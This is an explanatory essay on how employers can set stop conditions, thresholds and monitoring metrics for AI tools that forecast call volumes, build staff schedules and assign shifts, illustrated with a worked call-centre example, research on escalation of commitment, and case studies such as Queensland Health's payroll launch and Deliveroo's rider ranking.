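# Stop conditions and monitoring thresholds for AI tools that forecast, schedule and assign work

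## What these tools decide and what it means to stop one

Employers that run shifts must decide in advance how many people to bring in, when, and who does what. Call centres, hospitals, shops and warehouses use software for part of this planning. A forecasting tool predicts how much work will arrive in each period. A scheduling tool turns staffing needs into shifts for named people, and a matching tool assigns or offers particular people to particular shifts, tasks or posts. Two large examples are Amazon's warehouse staffing software and the nurse scheduling tool of the American hospital company HCA. The organisation that supplies such a tool is its provider, and the employer that uses it on its own workforce is the deployer.

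The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* summarises a survey of employers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, which found that software for managerial tasks was already widely used in most of those countries. The OECD's category includes location tracking and performance leaderboards as well as the allocation of schedules, activities and clients to workers, so the finding is only weak evidence about scheduling alone. Managers thought the software improved their decisions, but their concerns included unclear accountability.

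A stop condition is a rule under which the deployer must halt a tool or reduce its powers, and it settles some of that accountability beforehand. A halt interrupts different work depending on where in the planning the tool is used.

### One half-hour of work

An invented telephone advice line has 300 staff in 10 teams and publishes each day's schedule 14 days ahead. In a typical half-hour it receives 100 calls, which last six minutes on average. Staff work different shifts and some answer letters and emails, so only a small part of the 300 are on the phones at once.

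The forecasting tool supplies the figure of 100. The next step is arithmetic, and the standard version is the one that Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, in *Telephone Call Centers*, set out in 2003. A hundred calls of six minutes make 600 minutes of conversation, enough to keep 20 people busy for the whole half-hour. Twenty people would still be too few, because calls arrive in bunches and a queue that forms would never clear. The queueing formula known as Erlang C gives the extra margin:

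share of calls answered within time T = 1 − C × e^(−(N − R) × T / S)

Here N is the number of people on the phones, R is the load (20), S is the average length of a call, and C is the probability that all N are busy. *A practice-oriented overview of call center workforce planning* (Koole and Li, 2021) gives a common target of answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds. With 24 people the advice line would answer 76% in that time, and with 25 it would answer 84%. So it needs 25, and callers would wait 15 seconds on average. If breaks, training and sickness take up a fifth of working time, it has to roster 32.

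The scheduling tool receives a number like this for every half-hour and looks for the cheapest set of shifts that covers them all, within the rules on shift length, breaks and rest. Some centres then let staff choose their shifts in order of seniority, while others assign them with software that weighs individual preferences. On the day, a matching tool may decide which adviser takes which call.

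Suppose the forecast is wrong and calls actually arrive at 110 per half-hour. Nothing in the later steps would correct it. Gans and colleagues described a common practice of treating variation over days and weeks as completely predictable and passing a single figure to the later steps, though they also described planners who kept revising forecasts and rosters until the day arrived. Koole and Li, writing 18 years later, found that planners rarely update the forecast once the schedule exists.

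So the same 25 people face a load of 22. By the same formula, they answer 63% of calls within 20 seconds. The initial 10% error has more than tripled the average wait, from 15 seconds to 52. (Erlang C ignores callers who hang up, so the real queue would be somewhat shorter.) An error in call length has the same effect, because a hundred calls of 6.6 minutes also make a load of 22. *Workload forecasting for a call center* (2010) therefore forecasts both the number and the length of calls, though Gans and colleagues found many centres using a historical average for length.

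When the forecast is too low, callers wait longer. The share of advisers' phone time spent on calls also rises from 80% to 88%, and a manager who is short of people may cancel their meetings. When the forecast is too high, only staff are harmed. Koole and Li note that many centres keep flexible workers whose numbers they can raise or lower on the day. A surplus can mean lost hours for those workers. On an emergency line, or in a clinic where software matches nurses to patients, the person affected is a patient.

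### Forecasts, coded rules and conversation

The software behind these steps fails in different ways. A machine-learning forecast relies on patterns in past data, so it becomes less accurate when conditions change, possibly without any error message. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, point out that such a system can stay available and return technically valid answers while its predictions get worse. The process it replaced may have been simple, since Koole and Li (2021) found that most call centres forecast with homemade spreadsheets or by judgement. The earlier process's performance is the baseline against which the deployer compares the tool.

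An optimiser searches for the best schedule under rules that people have coded. In the nurse-rostering problems in *ASTOR* (2026), some rules are hard: at most one shift a day, no forbidden sequence of shifts, and fixed days off. Others are preferences, weighted by whether a nurse "slightly prefers", "prefers" or "strongly prefers" a shift. Optimisers fail when someone codes a rule wrongly or forgets one, or when the demand figures are bad, rather than drifting as forecasts do. A schedule can satisfy every coded rule and still leave the advice line short-staffed on Monday morning.

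Conversational agents, a newer type of tool, use a language model to draft a schedule from a request in ordinary words. Workforce.com, a provider of scheduling software, describes the one it sells in *Build your schedule in one conversation*. The company claims that once a manager picks a location and a week, the agent proposes a complete schedule based on availability, leave, past patterns, demand signals and budget targets. The manager can add instructions, such as keeping a named person off Mondays. The company also says that the agent creates no shifts until the manager approves the plan, and that it never publishes on its own. The American sales page, *AI Scheduling Agent*, adds that the agent applies the labour rules configured in the customer's account, so the deployer has to get those rules right.

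How far a language model can be trusted with those rules depends on the tool's design. In *SCHEDBench*, Sharma (2026) gave thirteen models more than a thousand scheduling problems, including nurse rosters, and varied the wording without changing the meaning. The models produced a smaller share of workable schedules when the problems were reworded. Of the changes Sharma tested separately, reordering the constraints had the clearest effect. This sensitivity is a problem in a tool that managers instruct by typing, but Sharma's result applies to models that write the schedule themselves. *StaffPro* (2025) describes a staffing agent that uses a conventional scheduling algorithm to enforce the constraints, on the grounds that prompting a language model alone would hardly produce good results. A deployer should ask its provider which design the tool uses.

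### Shadow, advisory and enforced mode

The same tool can have very different amounts of power. In shadow mode, for example, it runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. Engineers use shadow mode for other automatic controllers too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a new controller that logs what it would have done while the existing one still acts.

Shadow mode suits forecasts well, because the calls come in regardless of what the tool predicted. It suits schedules less well, because workers don't swap shifts or call in sick in response to a schedule they never see. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), a study of how companies run machine learning systems, could not evaluate a product in shadow mode if it depended on users' reactions, because users never saw the shadow output.

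In advisory mode, the tool recommends and a person decides. TechTarget's *Using AI to balance nursing workloads in infusion centers* describes this arrangement at the infusion centres of UCSF Health, a hospital system in San Francisco. Software suggests which nurse should take which patient, and the charge nurse, who runs the shift, accepts or rejects the suggestion. She may know, for instance, that a patient has reacted badly to an infusion and needs more care. In UCSF's own survey, 75% of nurses said the pacing of their assignments had improved.

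In enforced mode, the tool's output takes effect unless someone with special permission changes it. A practical test is whether the tool's schedule goes out when nobody acts, which happens in enforced mode but not in advisory mode. The difference can shrink in use. Workforce.com advertises its agent with the line "You used to build the schedule. Now you just approve it." If a manager approves every plan without reading it, an advisory tool works almost like an enforced one.

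### A complete stop condition

Suppose the advice line runs its forecasting tool in enforced mode, so the forecasts go straight into the schedule. One of its stop conditions might read as follows, with illustrative values.

| Part | The advice line's rule |
|---|---|
| Metric | Gap between calls received and the forecast in force when the schedule went out |
| Value | 10% or more, in either direction |
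| Window | Total over the past 14 days |
| Minimum data | 100 half-hours with complete call records |
| Action | The forecasting tool drops to shadow mode; planners forecast by spreadsheet, and the scheduling tool works from their figures |
| Person responsible | The planning manager on duty, by noon the next working day, without further approval |
| Restart condition | 14 days in shadow mode with a gap below 5%, and a written explanation of the failure |

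A metric is a quantity that someone measures regularly to judge the tool or its effects. The threshold is the value of that metric at which a stated response is due, here 10%. The metric, threshold, window and minimum data together make up the trigger, the full rule that starts a response. A rule that required the planning manager to investigate a 5% gap while the tool kept running would be an alert. The rule in the table is a stop condition because its action takes authority away from the tool.

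Organisations find the trigger hard to set. An engineer interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* described monitoring as metrics plus a condition on them that sets off alerts, and said that "no one knows how to set those predicate values". The right value depends on the window and the minimum data, because chance alone can cause large errors over short periods. Koole and Li show that when calls arrive independently at a known rate λ, the smallest average error any forecast can achieve is √(2/(πλ)), or about 8% for a half-hour with 100 expected calls. Even a perfect forecast of 100 would miss by 10% or more in roughly one half-hour out of three. A rule that checked single half-hours would therefore produce many false alarms, triggering when nothing had got worse. Over 100 such half-hours, the line receives about 10,000 calls, and chance typically moves the total by only about 1%.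 Real calls vary more than this, and a total can also hide errors, since a forecast that is too high on Mondays and too low on Tuesdays can still match the total.

Waiting also delays detection. If the tool starts forecasting 10% too low today, staff will first work an affected schedule in 14 days, and the window will take another 14 days to fill. The detection delay, which is the time from the start of a failure until the trigger fires, is then 28 days. A bigger error would fire the trigger sooner. By day 28, the advice line will have published a further 14 days of schedules based on the bad forecasts. Halting the tool doesn't correct those schedules, so someone has to repair them by hand.

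The remaining rows concern people. The planning manager needs stop authority, meaning both the recognised right and the practical ability to halt the tool. The manual fallback is the process by which people do the tool's work while it is halted, in this case using the spreadsheet. In a rollback, by contrast, the deployer returns to an earlier version of the software or its settings, and software continues to do the work. The restart condition is what someone must show before the tool regains its powers.

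Some events, such as a server outage at the provider, resemble a stop but aren't one. If an outage makes the scheduling tool unavailable for two days, planners need their manual fallback as they would after a stop, but no metric has crossed a threshold and nobody has judged the tool unfit. When the servers recover, the tool resumes with full powers without having to meet a restart condition. A deployer that logs the outage as a stop will think its safeguards work even though it has never tested them.

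A team manager who ignores one recommended shift overrides the tool but does not stop it. An override is a person's change to or rejection of the tool's output. The tool keeps running for the other nine teams and for the rest of that manager's team. The charge nurse at UCSF who reassigns a patient is also overriding the tool.

A dashboard that turns red when the gap passes 10%, with no action attached, is at most an alert, and if nobody has a duty to look at it, it is only a display. Naveed and colleagues make the same distinction, counting a technique as a response only when it changes the system or starts a change. They found that detection and notification were largely automated across their sources, while investigation and response still relied heavily on people, so a deployer can easily buy automated alerts and never set up the investigation and response. One engineer in the 2022 interviews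 had metrics of this sort, which helped to explain a drop in performance afterwards but probably could not have prevented it.

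## Why the limits are set before launch

Suppose the advice line had launched its forecasting tool without a stop condition, and six weeks later calls were running 11% above forecast. The managers who chose the tool could readily blame a public holiday or a customer mailing that nobody told the planners about, or say the tool needed a few more weeks of data. Any of these explanations could be true, but while the managers discussed them, the tool would stay on and new schedules would still be based on the low forecast.

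The case for setting limits before launch depends on three claims: that once a tool is running, the people responsible for it have reasons to interpret bad results favorably; that they will find a limit harder to explain away if they wrote it down before there were any results; and that the flexibility they give up matters less than the delay they avoid. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and the third is sometimes false.

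### Kind readings of bad results

A manager who has signed the contract, promised savings to the board and told 300 staff that their schedules would improve doesn't want to announce six weeks later that planners are going back to the spreadsheet. Psychologists have also described a less deliberate tendency called escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it.

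Staw (1976) introduced the idea with an experiment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. He had 240 business students play the financial officer of a company with an extra $10 million to put into one of two product lines. Some students made that choice, and others read that another officer had made it. All of them then saw five years of good or bad results for the chosen product and allocated a further $20 million. When the results were bad, the students who had made the choice gave the failing product significantly more money than the others did. Responsibility made no difference when the results were good.

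The finding has not replicated well. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) gave the same scenario, in Polish, to 365 participants, about one and a half times as many as Staw had. Participants put more money into the product that was doing better. Responsibility for the first choice had no detectable effect (p = 0.83), and neither did the combination of responsibility and bad news (p = 0.70), which matters most.

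Białek and colleagues left out one step from 1976, when the students who made the first choice also had to write a short justification of it. They dropped this step because it was not part of the hypothesis and because writing a justification might affect memory. But a manager who buys a scheduling tool usually has to write that kind of justification, a business case, so the omission may matter more to an employer than it did to the researchers.

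Other attempts produced mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a register of replications, lists the Polish failure and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's result. The researchers preregistered that replication, publicly fixing their methods before collecting data, for much the same reason that a deployer sets its limits before launch. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the stricter protocols of experimental economics. Their participants reacted differently to bad news when they had made the original investment and the news meant a financial loss.

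So an employer can't assume that every manager will escalate, but persistence often looks good to others. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated people who escalated after an earlier investment as more competent, warmer and more confident than people who didn't. A manager who knows her tool is failing may still gain by continuing to use it.

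True and false excuses for poor results sound much alike in a meeting, particularly when the results are unclear. The charitable explanation may be right, since new tools do have early problems and public holidays do upset forecasts. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) had people decide repeatedly how much to spend on marketing a software product. Some first received clear feedback and others ambiguous feedback, and then everyone received bad news. Only the group that had received ambiguous feedback escalated its spending. Half-hourly call counts are very prone to this ambiguity because they are noisy even when the forecast is right.

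### Whether a written limit holds

A limit written in advance removes some of that ambiguity. If the rule is 10% over 14 days, the managers can't easily dispute that an 11% gap is bad, though they can still argue about its cause. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) provides direct evidence that this helps. It compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence that a course of action was failing. Setting minimum targets, with a change of policy due if the results fell short, was among the three most effective.

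The other two successful methods concern how an employer treats its managers. One was to make a bad outcome less threatening, and the other was to judge people on how they made a decision rather than on how it turned out. The advice line could apply the first by telling the planning manager that a halt won't count against her, and the second by reviewing whether she followed the rule rather than whether the tool succeeded. If halting the tool could damage her career, she may not do it even when the stop condition is met.

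Later research on managers launching new products was less encouraging about minimum targets. The managers distorted incoming information to make the launch look more successful than it was, and a stopping rule they had chosen themselves did little to prevent this. They apparently struggled to define an accurate rule in a complex situation. A rule from an informed outside source reduced both the distortion and the tendency to carry on with the launch. This suggests that setting a number early isn't enough and that it matters who sets it. At the advice line, the planning manager should not pick the 10% alone. An analyst from outside the project could propose it, using the spreadsheet's past errors.

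Even a formal limit can fail under pressure, as happened when Queensland Health launched a new payroll and rostering system in March 2010. Queensland Health ran the Australian state's public hospitals and paid about 80,000 staff. The system was conventional software, not AI, but deployers of AI scheduling tools face the same kind of decision about whether to launch. The Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry, led by Richard Chesterman, examined that decision in its 2013 report.

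Queensland Health's payroll project had a readiness criterion that at first let the system leave acceptance testing only if it had no outstanding defects in the two most serious classes. Testers kept finding defects in the second most serious class. The people running the project then relaxed the criterion to let the system proceed with such defects if there was a plan for managing them. After the launch, the system paid many staff too little, too much or nothing at all. Queensland Health needed large numbers of extra payroll workers to process pay by hand, and estimates of the eventual cost reached about A$1.2 billion.

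The readiness criterion in Queensland correctly showed that the new payroll system wasn't ready, but the managers changed the criterion instead of the launch date. Delay was also risky. The supplier no longer supported the old system, and the managers feared it would fail before the new one arrived. A limit is much harder to obey when there is nothing safe to go back to, as Canada later found with its Phoenix pay system.

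### What the lost flexibility costs

A deployer that sets binding limits before launch will sometimes halt a tool that was working. Whether the limits are still worthwhile depends on how long its managers would take to decide without them.

Suppose that without a rule they would argue for d days and then reach the right answer. A rule saves those d days whenever the tool really has failed. When nothing is wrong, the rule sends the planners back to the spreadsheet for s days with no benefit. Let H be the daily harm that a failed tool does compared with the spreadsheet, B the daily benefit of a working one, and p the share of triggers that are genuine. The rule is worth having when

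p × H × d > (1 − p) × B × s

Suppose that managers without a rule would argue for 14 days before reaching the right answer, that a halted tool spends 14 days in shadow mode, and that a failed tool does three times as much harm in a day as a working one does good. The rule then does more good than harm if more than a quarter of its triggers are genuine. If the managers would need only two days, that threshold rises to 70%. An employer whose managers decide that quickly gains little from a rule, though most employers would be guessing how long their managers would take.

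Suppose the advice line is open for 20 half-hours a day, each like the one described earlier, with 110 calls arriving where the tool forecast 100. Over 14 days, the line receives 30,800 calls and answers 63% of them within 20 seconds, instead of the 80% it aims for. If people spend those two weeks arguing about whether to stop the tool, about 5,200 more callers wait longer than they should. Most of those callers will never know about the argument, but the planners using the spreadsheet notice the inconvenience of a needless halt at once. The drawbacks of stopping therefore tend to get more attention than the harm caused by delay.

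The calculation also shows when a pre-set limit would be a bad idea. If the trigger is badly designed, p is small because most of its alarms are false, and if the manual fallback has deteriorated, B is large because a needless halt does more damage. A deployer with both problems should fix them before giving anyone a rule for halting the tool.

### Limits that nobody can know yet

A better objection than cost is that nobody knows the right limits before seeing the tool work. A limit set before launch, such as having the advice line stop at 10% rather than 7% or 15%, may be arbitrary, and a manager who suspects this has a good reason to ignore the limit.

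The objection is partly right, but waiting doesn't solve the problem. The engineer quoted earlier, who said no one knows how to set these values, was talking about machine learning systems already in use. Running a tool produces data about it, but also gives its owners an interest in how people interpret that data.

Some limits are judgements about harm and don't depend on the tool. The advice line can decide before seeing any forecasts how long callers may reasonably wait, how much notice staff need of a changed shift, and how many cancelled training sessions are too many. If it wouldn't accept a 50-second average wait from a human planner, it doesn't need to find out whether the software will produce one before setting the limit.

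Planners can also use the baseline to judge before launch how strict a limit is. A year of old spreadsheet forecasts covers 26 fortnights. If the spreadsheet missed by 10% or more in five of them, a 10% limit would hold the tool to a stricter standard than the process it replaced. The planners might keep the limit anyway, since the tool is supposed to be better, but they would expect it to trigger now and then. Running the tool in shadow mode adds its own errors to the comparison.

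Where the deployer is still uncertain, it can set a provisional limit. A provisional limit of 10% still halts the tool at 10% until someone with the right to change the limit does so. It is provisional because named people will compare it with the results so far on a set date, say 90 days after launch. Before launch, they should write down what would persuade them to change it. If nobody holds the review, the limit stays in force, because otherwise the safeguard would lapse whenever people were too busy to review it.

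Where the evidence supports a range of limits, there is some reason to start at the strict end. A limit that is too strict causes needless halts, which planners will notice and complain about. If the limit is too loose, no one sees that it failed to trigger, and reviewers may mistake the absence of halts for good performance.

### Who may move a limit, and when

The review needs its own rules, because without them the managers will hold it informally on the day the tool crosses a limit. The advice line might adopt these rules.

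| Proposed change | Earliest time | Approver |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten a limit | At any time, with written reasons | Planning manager |
| Loosen a limit that the tool is meeting | The dated review | Head of operations |
| Loosen a limit that the tool is breaching | After the halt has taken effect | A director who had no part in choosing the tool |

Loosening a limit during a breach needs a different approver. Suppose the limit is 10%, the gap reaches 12%, and the planning manager can raise the limit to 15% that afternoon. She then decides whether the tool halts, just as she would without a limit, and the stop condition works only as an alert. At the dated review, with the gap at 4%, the same change is a judgement about the future, and nobody needs it to keep the tool running.

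The evidence for having someone else make the later decisions is modest but comes from a realistic setting. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested in a working organisation two pieces of advice about managing escalation that had rested mainly on research with students. They found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and later ones. The other advice, to reduce the risk that the project would fail, did not help. Clinical trials separate the roles more firmly by giving interim results to an independent monitoring board.

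An outside director will know less about forecasting than the planning manager and may sign whatever she recommends. The advice line can make that less likely by having her put her case in writing and identify which parts she could have argued before the breach. Sometimes her case will be good. For example, if a faulty phone system has been counting every call twice, the gap is a measurement error and the director can let the tool resume the same day. The tool still halts before the appeal, because otherwise it would keep running through another period of discussion.

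People can also loosen a limit without changing the number. Extending the window from 14 days to 28 dilutes a sudden failure with two weeks of good results. Raising the minimum amount of data delays the trigger, and excluding "unusual" days can remove the days on which the tool failed. Applying the new rule to past data catches most of these changes. If the rule would have cancelled or delayed an earlier trigger, it should be treated as a loosening.

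### When the author of a limit withdraws it

Separate approvers protect a limit from the planning manager, but the organisation's leaders can still rewrite the table above whenever they like. In a recent example, several of the companies that build the largest AI models have published conditions under which they would stop.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such policies, which deal with severe risks such as help with biological weapons. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found conditions for halting deployment plans in nine of the policies and for halting development in eight. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had both in its policy. All twelve policies also included provisions for revising them.

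Anthropic used that power in February 2026, when a new version of its policy dropped the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

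That is a serious argument about a danger that one company's pause might not reduce. A staffing department can't easily make the same argument, because the advice line's callers are better off when it stops using its own bad forecasts, whatever other advice lines do. But the pledge was most needed when a pause would be expensive, and it bound Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agreed with it.

Publication at least let anyone compare the old text with the new one and ask the company to explain the change. A deployer can get the same benefit on a small scale by giving its stop conditions to the staff whose shifts depend on them and telling those staff about every amendment. Its leaders could still withdraw a limit, but the staff it was meant to protect would know.

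### What official guidance wants defined

An outside authority could hold a deployer to its limits more firmly than the deployer's own promise does. Official guidance partly does this. myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4* reproduces Manage 2.4, the item on deactivating systems in the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under this item, organisations should have mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. They should also assign the responsibilities for doing so and make sure people understand them.

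The item's suggested actions cover most of the advice line's stop condition. NIST suggests that organisations have protocols and metrics for deciding whether to bypass or deactivate a system, and that they regularly review the thresholds for doing so. They should also plan backup systems, investigate the cause after a halt, and set criteria for returning an updated system to use. NIST gives no numbers, which is reasonable in a document for every kind of AI. It treats the thresholds as part of continual monitoring and doesn't plainly say that they must exist at launch.

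Australia's technical standard for AI in government, published by the Digital Transformation Agency, is more specific about timing. Under its required criteria, agencies must use the design stage to select metrics and define how people will oversee and control the system. Before or during deployment, they must have plans to keep critical systems operating through disruptions, and must introduce the system in phases. Once it is running, *Statement 38* requires them to monitor performance and drift against "pre-defined metrics" and ensure that operators understand when, why and how to intervene.

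The criteria that would turn a measurement into a halt are only recommendations. One, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 36*, describes an automatic return to the last stable version after a "pre-defined critical failure", with people deciding what to do about lesser failures. Another covers defining when the system should send alerts. An agency could therefore meet the required criteria with a list of metrics and operators who have a general idea of when to step in, without agreeing on a number at which the tool stops.

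## What to measure

The advice line's stop condition uses one metric, the gap between calls and forecast over 14 days. That gap can stay at zero while callers wait over a minute every Monday. It also doesn't measure whether a scheduling tool rosters someone for nine days running, or whether a matching tool keeps giving the same people the worst shifts. Each kind of tool needs its own metrics, and some obvious ones can improve while things get worse.

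### Forecasts

In the formulas below, F is the forecast number of calls for a period, A is the actual number, and Σ means the sum over all periods.

bias = Σ(F − A) / ΣA

weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) = Σ|F − A| / ΣA

mean absolute scaled error (MASE) = average of |F − A| / average of |A − A′|

Bias shows whether the forecast is too high or too low overall. WAPE ignores the direction of each error, so errors can't cancel, and divides their sum by the total actual volume. If each error were divided by the volume in its own half-hour instead, forecasting two calls when one came would count as a 100% error. In MASE, A′ is the figure for the same day a week earlier, so the denominator is the error a planner would make by copying last week. A MASE above 1 means the tool does worse than copying. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed this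 kind of scaling, with the denominator taken from past data.

Suppose the advice line has 25 people on the phones throughout the week. Calls run 12% above the forecast every Monday and 2% below it on the other six days.

| | Monday | Each other day | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast calls | 2,000 | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Actual calls | 2,240 | 1,960 | 14,000 |
| Answered within 20 seconds | 57% | 87% | 82% |
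| Average wait | 68 seconds | 12 seconds | 21 seconds |

The week's bias is zero, and its WAPE is 3.4%, not far above the 1.8% that chance alone would cause in daily figures. The line meets its weekly target of answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds, and the 14-day stop condition never triggers. Yet Monday's callers wait more than five times as long as callers on other days, and Monday's staff get hardly any pause between calls. Chance can't explain this, because it typically moves a day's total by about 45 calls and Monday's forecast is off by 240.

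MASE does detect the problem here, because last Monday's figure is a good guide to this Monday's. Copying the figure from the same day last week would miss by about 50 calls a day because of random variation, and the tool misses by 69 on average, so its MASE is about 1.4. Planners can see from this that something is wrong, but not where. To find out where, they need the bias for each weekday, which is −10.7% for Mondays. It is also worth measuring bias by time of day and type of call, though each extra breakdown adds another chance of a false alarm, which matters when the deployer sets its thresholds.

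For all these metrics, as for the stop condition, planners should score the forecast that was current when the schedule went out, not a later revision. They should also count repeat calls separately, because callers who give up and call again on a short-staffed day make demand look higher than it was.

### Schedules

The basic metric for a schedule is uncovered hours. For each half-hour, the planners subtract the people rostered from the people needed, ignore any surplus, and add up the shortfalls. The result depends heavily on where the "people needed" figure comes from. On the Mondays above, the tool forecast a need for 25 people and rostered 25, which gives no uncovered hours. But the line needed 28 people for the calls that actually came, so it was three short for ten hours, or 30 uncovered hours every Monday. A deployer should record both figures, since the first tests the scheduling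 tool and the second tests the forecast and the schedule together.

A rest-rule breach is a pair of shifts with less time between them than the law or the contract requires, such as the 11 hours a day in the EU's Working Time Directive. An optimiser with correctly coded rules should produce none, so planners should investigate even a single breach in a published schedule. They should count again after the shifts have been worked, because swaps and late changes create breaches after the optimiser has run. They can use the same records to find each person's longest run of consecutive shifts, which is more useful than the average because the average barely moves when one adviser works nine days in a row.

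The rate of changes after publication is the number of shifts that the employer adds, cancels or moves once staff have seen the schedule, divided by the number of shifts published. Swaps that staff ask for belong in a separate count. Suppose the advice line publishes 3,000 shifts a fortnight and changes 90 of them. The rate is 3% whether 90 people have one change each or 15 people have six each, so planners also need the number of changes per person.

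The refused-preference rate is the share of all requests that the schedule doesn't meet. It can fall even when staff are no happier with their schedules. If the tool refuses 30 of 600 requests, the rate is 5%. If staff then learn that nobody gets Saturdays off and stop asking, the tool might refuse 12 of 400, and the rate falls to 3%. The number of requests has to appear beside the rate, and requests for days off should be counted separately from requests for particular shifts.

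The last few metrics deserve attention alongside cover, because there is decent evidence that unstable schedules harm staff. Schneider and Harknett (2019), in *Consequences of Routine Work-Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Well-Being*, surveyed nearly 28,000 hourly workers at large American shops and restaurant chains. Those with unstable schedules reported more psychological distress, worse sleep and less happiness, and these outcomes were much more strongly associated with unstable schedules than with low wages. Conflict between work and home life accounted for more of the association than money worries did. The survey can't prove that the schedules were the cause, since people in poor health may end up in the jobs with the worst hours.

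An experiment at the clothing company Gap gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, though it was mainly about business results. For *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, Williams, Lambert, Kesavan and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 28 stores in and around San Francisco and Chicago into two groups. All the stores gave two weeks' notice of schedules and had stopped using on-call shifts. In 19 of them, managers also tried to keep shift times steadier from week to week, promised a core of staff more regular hours and let people swap shifts through an app. Median sales in those 19 stores rose by 7% and sales per hour of labour by 5%. A later journal analysis by Kesavan and colleagues (2022) found a smaller rise in sales, 3.3%, and a similar rise in productivity, about 5%.

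The Gap experiment tested a package of changes, including extra staff in some stores, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from stable schedules. They still make it hard to argue that stable schedules must cost the employer money. The researchers also traced many late schedule changes to headquarters, which altered promotions and sent stores inaccurate information about deliveries. The advice line should therefore record why each shift changed. Otherwise it may halt a scheduling tool because of changes that headquarters caused.

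### Matching, and who gets the good shifts

A matching tool's fill rate is the share of open shifts or posts that have someone in them when the work starts. Time to fill is how long each one stayed open. Both measures are needed because a shift that nobody takes has no time to fill and tends to drop out of the average. If a tool fills 40 of 50 shifts in a median of two hours, and planners with a phone list used to fill 48 in five hours, the tool is faster but worse, because it leaves 10 shifts empty instead of two.

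A tool can also fill shifts quickly with the wrong people. An assignment counts as failed or ended if the person doesn't turn up or if someone ends the match within a set period, such as one shift for a call queue or three months for a permanent post. Skill mismatch is the share of assignments where the person lacks a skill or level of experience that the work requires. The deployer has to write down those requirements first. Otherwise, loosening the definition of "qualified" will raise the fill rate and leave no record of the change.

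The last thing to measure is how the tool distributes hours and desirable shifts among staff. Planners can ask staff which shifts they consider good, list each person's hours and good shifts, and then compare groups. The usual comparison is a selection-rate ratio, one group's rate of getting something divided by another's. For example, one of the advice line's teams has 30 people, 10 of them over 50. The tool gives the weekday daytime shifts that most of the team wants to 12 of the 20 younger staff (60%) and 4 of the 10 older ones (40%).

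selection-rate ratio = 40% / 60% = 0.67

The US *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of an adverse effect on the group with the lower rate. But the ratio would have been 0.91 if one more older adviser had got a daytime shift in place of a younger one. A lottery for the same 16 shifts would produce a ratio below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. Across all 300 staff, with the groups in the same proportions, a lottery would produce one only about 3% of the time, and a ratio of 0.67 would be strong evidence of a real difference.

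The advice line should compare groups across the whole organisation and use team figures only as a reason to look closer. Twelve schedules for the same 30 people provide less evidence than one schedule for 360 people, because a tool that favours someone in January will probably favour them in February.

Some harms would not show up in these comparisons. The food delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its Italian riders by how reliably they worked the sessions they had booked and how often they worked on weekend evenings, the busiest times. Higher-ranked riders could book the next week's sessions from 11 on Monday morning, while others had to wait until 3 or 5 in the afternoon and take what was left. Riders could lose ranking if they cancelled less than 24 hours ahead or didn't log in.

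On 31 December 2020 the Tribunal of Bologna ruled that this system discriminated indirectly, because it treated riders who were absent through illness or a strike the same as those who were absent for no good reason. The court ordered Deliveroo, which had already dropped the system, to pay €50,000 to the unions that brought the case. The ranking may well have worked by the company's metrics, since it rewarded riders for turning up when demand was high.

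Calculating a selection-rate ratio would have required data on which riders were ill or had joined a strike, which an employer often should not collect. The practical test is to read the rule before launch and, for every input that lowers a person's chance of getting work, ask which lawful or unavoidable reasons could produce it. After launch, the employer could track how many people lost ranking and the reasons they gave.

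### Fast proxies and slow outcomes

These metrics become available at very different speeds.

| Available after | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Minutes | Waiting times, open shifts filled |
| Days, once a schedule exists | Uncovered hours against the forecast, rest-rule breaches, runs of shifts, refused preferences |
| Weeks | Error of the forecast behind a schedule, uncovered hours against actual demand, changes after publication, failed assignments |
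| Months | Resignations, sickness, injuries, complaints, differences between groups |

Stop conditions rely on the upper rows because six months is too long to wait before halting a bad tool. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) explains that the true answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers similarly use changes in its incoming data as a stand-in for its accuracy. An advice line could detect a shift in its mix of callers days before it knows the forecast errors. But such a shift doesn't always hurt the forecast, and the forecast can also fail without one.

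There is little published evidence on how well such monitoring works. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covered 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine included an evaluation in live use, and 45 included no formal evaluation. Naveed and colleagues call for more work on validating proxies. They also warn that measures of a model can miss harm downstream, as when a recommendation system's accuracy holds steady while its users become less satisfied.

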